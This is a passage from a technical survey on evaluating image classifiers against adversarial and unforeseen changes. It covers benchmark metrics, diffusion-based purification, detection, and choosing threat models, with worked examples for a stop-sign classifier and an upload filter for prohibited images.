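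Warps seem to be the main reason. They were the hardest type on average, and the best ratios any network achieved, averaged over strengths, were 38.48 for Elastic and 50.35 for StAdv. None of the three networks ranked highest on average achieved either ratio. Longer perceptual training raised the worst-case ratio for every attack type except Elastic, for which it lowered the ratio. A million extra synthetic training images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but left the worst case about the same. Since one failure among 180 determines the worst-case score, a defender has to improve robustness to the weakest type before other improvements can raise that score.

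The second measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether accuracy drops suddenly when an attack gets slightly harder. It is the largest value of

|acc(h, P_1) − acc(h, P_2)| / |s(P_1) − s(P_2)|,

where P_1 is an attack from training, P_2 is any other attack, and the strength s is the specialist's error. Only pairs whose strengths differ by at most 3 percentage points count. A defence that degrades smoothly has a low constant.

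The constant is hard to interpret in practice. The network with the best average has a constant of 1,901. If accuracy and strength have the same units, as the definition implies, even a 100-point drop in accuracy produces this value only if the two strengths differ by about 0.05 points. Specialists' errors vary by more than that between training runs, so two nearly equal strengths can produce a huge constant by chance. The constant also depends on how many attacks a network trained on. One network scored 1.75, but it trained on only one of the 180 attacks, which left few pairs to compare.

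### Predicting robustness to unseen attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks in *OODRobustBench* to see whether progress on the usual leaderboard carries over to other attacks. Most of the networks were trained on l_∞ or l_2 noise. Each faced six attacks outside its training: its own norm at a larger radius, the other norm, StAdv, ReColorAdv and two attacks bounded by LPIPS. The researchers then fitted a straight line between robustness to the training attack and robustness to each of the six.

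Robustness at one radius or norm predicted robustness at another well, with R², the share of the variation that the linear fit explains, above 0.7. For networks trained on l_∞ noise on CIFAR-10, R² was close to zero for StAdv and the Lagrangian perceptual attack. Robustness to noise did predict robustness to ReColorAdv well, which made it the exception among changes outside the norm balls. This agrees with the earlier account of single networks, in which small recolourings overlap with the l_∞ ball and warps do not.

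Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a network with perfect robustness to its training attack. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy under the six unseen attacks would be about 52% for l_∞ training and 35% for l_2 training. These ceilings are rough, especially for attacks where the line explains almost none of the variation, but they indicate that better noise robustness alone would leave large gaps.

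A few networks do much better than the lines predict. The table lists six CIFAR-10 networks from the 2024 standings that were trained on l_∞ noise. "Shifted data" is accuracy under the training attack on images that come from other sources or have random corruptions. The last column ranks networks by the mean of their accuracy under the six unseen attacks and on shifted data.

| Method | Training noise | Six unseen attacks | Shifted data | Rank on training noise | Rank on the rest |
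|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 69.5% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 2 | 1 |
| BDM | 70.7% | 35.8% | 44.4% | 1 | 2 |
| HE | 53.8% | 46.2% | 32.4% | 70 | 3 |
| DKL | 67.7% | 35.4% | 42.4% | 3 | 4 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 22 | 57 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 76 | 99 |

BDM trains on images from a diffusion model, and AS combines two networks. HE changes how the network scales its features, and it almost matched AS on unseen attacks despite doing 16 points worse than AS on the noise it trained on. Such outliers are the most promising results in the benchmark, but they need testing with a gradient-free attack because all four unseen attacks outside the norm balls rely on gradients.

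Practice has changed little since then. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) chose four networks as high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, and all four had been trained on l_∞ noise of 4/255. None of the three benchmark papers tests a multimodal model such as GPT-4o, so their rankings are weak evidence of how today's largest systems would perform under optimised snow or warps.

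### Random corruptions

ImageNet-C, the standard test of random damage, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. Its score is the network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds, so lower is better. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ImageNet-C with UA2 and with random versions of UA2's eight attacks.

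| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | Random versions | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| l_∞ noise, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| l_2 noise, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

AugMix and DeepAugment, which train on randomly altered images, do better than the adversarially trained networks on both random tests, but worse when an attacker optimises the same kinds of change. In these tests, which defence does better depends less on the type of change than on whether an attacker searches for the worst case.

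Models that handle corruptions best can have almost no defence against an attacker. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's corruption leaderboard when Li and colleagues tested it, classified 83.5% of shifted or corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 1.0% under l_∞ noise and none under the four attacks outside the norm balls. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which covers 55 ImageNet models, also found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

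Combining the two tests can expose weaknesses that neither shows alone. When Li and colleagues attacked images that already had random Gaussian noise on them, robust accuracy fell by 9 points on average, but HAT's fell by 46.

### Cleaning the input

Purification changes the input instead of the classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image, enough to drown the attacker's pattern.
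2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, which pulls the image towards natural ones.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

None of these steps is specific to a particular attack, so purification seems well suited to unforeseen ones. The first difficulty is measuring whether it works, because the attacker needs the gradient of the loss through a long chain of denoising steps, and the random noise changes that gradient on every run.

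One shortcut, BPDA, computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this fails against diffusion models. A blur filter or JPEG compression barely changes a clean image, so the approximation is good. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient points the wrong way.

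A stronger attack computes the true gradient through the whole chain, one segment at a time to save memory, and averages it over many random runs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* concludes that such attacks can break diffusion-based defences. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under l_∞ noise of 8/255. Its accuracy was 78.5% against BPDA and 42.2% against full gradients, though the two tests used different classifiers behind the purifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar full-gradient estimate of about 47%.

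Dou and colleagues' own purifier uses a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the rest. Adversarial noise disturbs the relations between patches, so the rebuilt patches fit badly. The purifier makes small changes to the image, step by step, to reduce this error before classification. The best version, which they also fine-tuned with a classification loss, kept 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

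| Attack on the best AMRM-Pure version (l_∞ 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over random runs | 85.4% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 75.8% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over 20 random runs | 62.1% |

Dou and colleagues use the AutoAttack figure to claim a lead over adversarial training, whose best network of the same design scored 63.4%. But they also note that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. Under the strongest attack on each, the purifier scores 62.1%, so the two are about level. The purifier's figures come from 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points. The purifier reached this level without the million extra training images that its rivals used.

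### What "unseen" means for purifiers

Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the purifier on l_∞ noise, so they count l_1 and l_2 noise as "unseen threats". They report 65.1% accuracy under l_1 noise and 73.6% under l_2 noise. Both threats are still norm balls, so these results don't measure robustness to warps, recolourings or generated images.

Purifiers probably help less against changes such as rotation and relighting than against faint noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the perturbation instead. Smoothing can weaken faint noise, but it does not move a displaced edge back. A purifier also pulls images towards natural ones, and it has nothing to remove from a slightly rotated or relit photograph because the photograph is already natural.

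*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) states that existing defences fail against recent unrestricted attacks, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists a diffusion-based attack that remains effective against the purification defence DiffPure. *NAPPure* (2025) is a purifier designed specifically for perturbations other than noise added to the pixels, so a defender who chooses it is still making an assumption about the attack.

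Purifiers are also missing from the main comparisons. MultiRobustBench, following RobustBench, accepts only networks that always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. This excludes DiffPure, whose output varies between runs, and AMRM-Pure, which runs an optimisation on each input. The rules exist because standard attacks are unreliable against such systems, but they leave purifiers without a common test on warps or colour changes.

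### Rejecting suspect inputs

A system can also refuse to answer. The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed allows this, but it requires a minimum accuracy on ordinary pictures so that a defender cannot win by rejecting everything.

Detection methods look for signs that inputs fall outside the usual distribution. *USAD* (2026) applies statistical tests to sets of examples, with 50 adversarial images per set in its ImageNet experiments. This suits a service under sustained attack better than one that must check a single image, since one altered image among 49 ordinary ones would barely change the set's statistics.

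*USAD* also tests attacks prepared on a different network from the one the detector uses, to represent a defender who does not know the attacker's architecture. Detection remained strong. But the defender in that experiment still knows the kind of change, which on CIFAR-10 is faint noise with a budget of 4/255, half the usual l_∞ radius. A detector that recognises such noise may pass a rotated photograph as ordinary, which is in a sense correct, because people often submit tilted photographs. Rejecting all of them would make the system useless to those people, so the classifier itself has to handle natural-looking changes.

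## How to choose a threat model for an evaluation

Benchmarks use fixed lists of attacks so that every model faces the same test. Someone evaluating a particular product must decide which changes belong in N(x). A good score against the wrong changes can be worse than no score, because the owner may conclude from it that the product is safe.

### Starting from the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a threat model should follow from what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want one particular error or any error. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the network's weights to the results of a few queries. Gilmer and colleagues sort the actions an attacker is allowed to take into five groups.

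| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | Getting past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam that advertises a product |
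| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports a search that found no real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible. Subtlety can help, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for instance, can crop the video oddly because viewers will put up with it.

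Well over fifty defence papers used the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random image and may add noise within a norm ball. In several of these papers' motivating examples, a simpler attack needs no machine learning. For example, a driver can defeat a traffic camera by coating the licence plate with a spray that overexposes the photograph, so a human reviewer can't read the plate either.

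The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this easier. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the standard network misclassified 5.2% of these images and the l_∞-trained network misclassified 13.2%. An attacker who may choose the image would therefore need about 19 attempts on average against the standard network and 8 against the l_∞-trained one.

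Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that an ordinary test set does not reflect deployment either, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a defence reduces total error when

p > loss / (loss + gain),

where "loss" is the accuracy it costs on ordinary inputs and "gain" is the accuracy it adds on attacked ones. For Laidlaw and colleagues' two networks, the loss was 8 points and the gain under l_∞ noise was 49, so attackers would have to supply more than 14% of all inputs. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 1.6%. For two other models, Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1%, based on an attack of only ten steps. A stronger attack would probably shrink the gain and raise the threshold.

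### What norm balls are still good for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, say that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute. They call the norm ball "highly limited" but defend its use because it is precisely defined. They also think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient, and say the ball lets researchers compare methods. They find progress much harder to measure in research on attacks against language models, which has no such bound.

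Robustness inside the ball is strictly necessary only if N(x) contains the ball, which requires an attacker who can set individual pixels. Someone who uploads a file can do that, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no robustness to noise, also failed on about four fifths of the images in the ImageNet-UA attacks, which is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' prediction. But it did better on those attacks than a noise-trained ResNet-50, so an evaluator could not have used the noise results to choose between the two networks.

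Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to test robustness: to stop a real adversary, to find rare failures and to measure how far machines fall short of people. Rare failures matter even to a developer who faces no adversary. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. But the search is informative only if it covers the changes that occur in practice. For evaluations with no adversary, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls for a description of the operating conditions "without inventing an attacker".

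Norm balls remain a sensible test bed for comparing training methods. Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether it studies real security or advances scientific understanding, and a claim about a product concerns real security.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

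The company's sample contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so it would not have included a gradient attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites the earlier work and adds no new incidents. Neither study concerns photographs.

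Evidence about the time, money and effort an attack takes is directly useful to an evaluator. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how long an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a monetary cost for anything, and none measured human effort.

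Attackers also face more than a classifier. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer must get past all of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academic studies often isolate models that in practice are parts of larger systems.

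### A procedure in eight steps

1. Name the system and the harm. The harm is an event in the world, such as a car driving through a junction, and a wrong label may or may not lead to it. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting how far an attack demonstrably got, from a change inside the model to a real safety consequence.
2. List the changes that an attacker or nature can make. Keep two lists, because an attacker searches for damaging changes and the weather does not. Begin with whatever is cheap and needs no expertise.
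3. Decide what must stay the same. This may be the class, the identity of a person or the message of an advertisement. Ask people to label a sample of altered images. Whether they notice the change matters only if noticing it would stop the attack.
4. Set budgets by human judgement or physical limits. Strengthen each change until, say, one person in ten no longer gives the original label, or until it exceeds what the camera's position, the sun or the attacker's money allows.
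5. Choose a search that suits each family. A grid works for two or three parameters, including rotations, where gradient search fails. Snowfall or noise needs gradients, with a gradient-free attack as a check.
6. Hold some attacks back from the developers. These should include at least one whole family of changes, because a held-back strength of a familiar attack is an easier test.
7. Test combinations, starting with changes that occur together or that one tool can apply at once.
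8. Report results by attack, by strength and for the union, alongside accuracy on unaltered images.

The search in step 5 needs checking before anyone trusts its results. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to see whether more attacks succeed. They also recommend removing the limit on the change, after which every attack should eventually succeed. Accuracy should never rise when the attacker gets more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues call such a rise "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The attack's implementation also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate the robustness claims based on them, and describes AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations.

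### A traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car uses a camera to recognise stop signs, and the harm is that it fails to stop. An attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and wind and overgrown trees can have the same effect. No classifier can read a sign that is missing or covered, so the car needs another safeguard, such as a map of junctions, which the evaluator should test separately. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make cars misread signs, so most of the testing should focus on natural variation.

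Physical limits set most of the budgets. The following figures are invented but realistic:

- A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres per second. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in about 19 metres, so it should recognise the sign at least 25 metres away.
- If the sign becomes legible at 60 metres, the car has 2.5 seconds, or about 75 frames at 30 frames per second.
- If the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the camera views it 3 to 7 degrees from head-on.
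- If the sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, the sign grows from about 21 to 50 pixels across.

The test should therefore cover small signs at slight angles, bent posts, low sun, headlights, rain and dirt. The 30-degree rotations used in research would be rare on a road. Some changes are unfair because they alter the correct answer. In many countries, give-way signs are triangles that point down and warning signs are triangles that point up, so a half turn makes one resemble the other. A large hue shift can also change a sign's meaning by turning it from red to blue. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing norm-bounded noise in training with model-based changes, which can represent visible differences in lighting or weather.

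Stickers need a different formula from the adversarial risk used so far, which lets the adversary choose a new change for every image. A vandal chooses one sticker s and cannot adjust it as the car approaches. If v stands for the viewing conditions (distance, angle, light), the two risks are

fixed sticker: max_s E_v [ error(s, v) ],

new sticker for every view: E_v [ max_s error(s, v) ].

The risk from a fixed sticker is never higher than the risk from stickers the attacker can swap between frames, and it may be far lower. Suppose that each of ten equally common viewing conditions has some sticker that fools the classifier, but no single sticker works in more than three. The risk is then at most 30% for a fixed sticker and 100% if the attacker can swap stickers between frames. *AdvScene* (2026) evaluates adversarial patches by holding a finished patch fixed while the distance, viewpoint,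 camera pose and scene change.

To test a sign classifier against stickers, an evaluator can use gradients to optimize sticker designs over many simulated views, then print the best few and photograph them on a real sign. The test should also include random stickers and ordinary graffiti, because they require no skill. Stickers should cover no more of the sign than they can while drivers still read it correctly.

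The final score should count whole approaches to a junction rather than single frames, because one misread frame out of 75 may do no harm. For natural conditions, the evaluator can report the share of approaches in which the car fails to recognise the sign by 25 metres, weighted by how common each condition is. The hardest conditions can also be listed separately. For stickers, the evaluator should report the failure rate with the worst sticker found. The evaluator can leave out small l_∞ noise unless someone could tamper with the camera's data.

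### A filter for known prohibited images

A website might compare every upload with a list of known prohibited pictures, such as intimate photographs shared without consent. The harm is that another copy reaches viewers. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar case and class it as content-preserving, because the altered picture must still clearly show the person the uploader wants to harass.

The uploader can change every pixel and doesn't need to be subtle. Likely changes include cropping, mirroring, rotating, recolouring, adding a border or caption, and photographing a screen. The evaluator sets the budget for each change by having raters compare altered copies with the original, and stops where the raters can no longer tell that the picture is the same. A crop beyond that point, such as one that leaves only a patch of wallpaper, gets past the filter but does no harm.

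Gilmer and colleagues showed that a norm-ball defence may help little against changes outside the norm ball. They took the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on l_∞ noise, which nobody had broken within the l_∞ limit used in training, and changed only pixels more than two steps away from the strokes of the digit. Its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which requires no knowledge of the network. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

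The number of attempts therefore belongs in the threat model. If a share q of permitted copies gets past the filter, an uploader who tries k of them at random succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k,

as long as the attempts are independent. With q = 5%, the chance is 14% after three attempts, 40% after ten and 99% after a hundred. A site that bans people after one detected upload faces a much weaker attacker than a site that lets them keep trying, unless they can easily open new accounts. If the filter runs on users' own devices, attackers can copy it and test as many versions as they like. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to allow secrets only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries.

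A crop has four parameters, mirroring has two settings and rotation has one angle, so a coarse grid can cover each of these changes separately. Combinations matter more here than for road signs, because an uploader can crop, tilt and recolour a picture in seconds with any photo editor. A random search over all the settings at once is a reasonable way to start testing them. Small l_∞ noise also belongs in this test, since the uploader can add it and keep the picture recognisable.

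A filter that blocked every upload would pass all these tests, so the evaluator must compare filters at the same rate of false matches. That rate has to be tiny, because on a site with ten million innocent uploads a day, 0.01% would block 1,000 of them. For defences that can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the results change with the rejection threshold.

### How the score can change the ranking

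The next table contains invented figures for two such filters, tested on altered copies of 100 prohibited images. Each percentage is the share of images that the filter caught.

| Invented example | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 80% | 60% |
| Rotations | 78% | 60% |
| Recolouring | 46% | 60% |
| Average over the three attacks | 68% | 60% |
| Worst attack | 46% | 60% |
| Union | 46% | 30% |

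Filter A has higher average and union accuracy, and filter B has higher accuracy on the worst attack. When A misses an image after a crop or a rotation, it also misses that image after recolouring, so its union accuracy equals its accuracy under recolouring. B's misses are spread across different images, and it misses 70 of the 100 in at least one altered form.

Write c_a(x) = 1 if the model is right about image x under attack a, and 0 otherwise. With E as the average over images and w_a as the weight of attack a, the scores are

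average = Σ_a w_a · E[ c_a(x) ],

worst attack = min_a E[ c_a(x) ],

union = E[ min_a c_a(x) ].

The average suits changes that nobody chooses, provided the weights match how often each occurs. If 80% of altered copies in circulation were recoloured and each of the other changes accounted for 10%, A's average would fall to 52.6% and B's would be higher. The worst-attack score suits cases where someone picks one kind of change and applies it to everything, such as the maker of a program that recolours whole collections. The union is the right score for this filter because an uploader can try each change on a picture until one works.

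Carlini and colleagues also prefer taking the worst result for each image, which gives the union accuracy. They note that the worst single attack usually gives nearly the same figure, which is plausible when all the attacks search the same norm ball. The gap can be larger when the attacks come from different families. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network had 37.7% accuracy under its worst attack and a union accuracy of 32.5%.

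Changing the perturbation strength can also reorder models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the radius around the one RobustBench uses. Under l_2 noise, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under l_∞ noise all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. They propose ranking models by the gap between each model's accuracy and the best accuracy of any model at the same radius, summed over all radii. This avoids choosing a single radius, but a buyer whose attackers can only make small changes would do better to read the curve of accuracy against radius over the range those attackers can reach.

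Success rates also can't be compared directly when the attackers' abilities or goals differ, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns. For example, if a sticker works on 20% of approaches and a crop works on 20% of uploads, we can't tell from those rates which product is safer.

### Objections to a chosen list

Developers can train on the attacks in a published list, and evaluators can leave out attacks that a favoured model fails. The usual answer to the first problem is to keep some attacks secret. Gilmer and colleagues suggest withholding whole families of content-preserving changes, and Carlini and colleagues warn developers not to train on the rotations and corruptions used to test general robustness. The withheld family should work by a different mechanism from the attacks in training. Small recolourings, for instance, are a poor test of how a network trained on noise handles unfamiliar attacks.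 Every score that developers see helps them tune their next model, so evaluators need to replace their secret attacks from time to time.

Publishing the list of transformations, with their budgets and weights, before any results are known makes selective evaluation harder, because outsiders can ask, for example, why a test of an image filter contains no crops. Neither this nor holding out some transformations stops a determined attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues themselves doubt that held-out transformations would be a complete solution.

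Another objection is that no list is complete. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, accept this and conclude that defenders should plan for quick updates, with a grace period after each new attack. An evaluator can reveal one of the held-back attacks and measure how long the developers take to recover. In the full version of the problem, the defender sees examples of the new attack but does not know how the attacker made them.

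This reply is more convincing for the image filter than for the car. Users can report a picture that got through, and the site can take it down. The first evidence of a new attack on road signs might be a crash, so the car needs safeguards that do not depend on the classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry that owners who trust a guarantee may see no need for other security measures. But a norm-ball certificate is unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. They also note that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for its wrong label.

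If a threat model is very broad, every model may look equally bad. In MultiRobustBench, all 16 networks did worse than random guessing against their worst attack. Excluding changes that the attacker cannot make, or that would fool people too, partly fixes this. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that an attacker without limits can usually get past any defence, which makes tests with such an attacker more useful as sanity checks than as realistic threat models.

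Evaluators can also judge each attack separately. Dai and colleagues describe a version of their benchmark in which every attack has its own pass mark, so a buyer can require 95% accuracy under crops and accept 60% under heavy recolouring. Their competitiveness ratio compares each model with a specialist trained on the attack, which separates models that all score poorly. But it can also make a poor model look good. If the specialist's accuracy is only 20%, a model with a ratio of 90 has an accuracy of 18%. Equally low scores are sometimes the correct result. If every filter on the market misses half of all simple crops, a site needs human reviewers whichever filter it buys.
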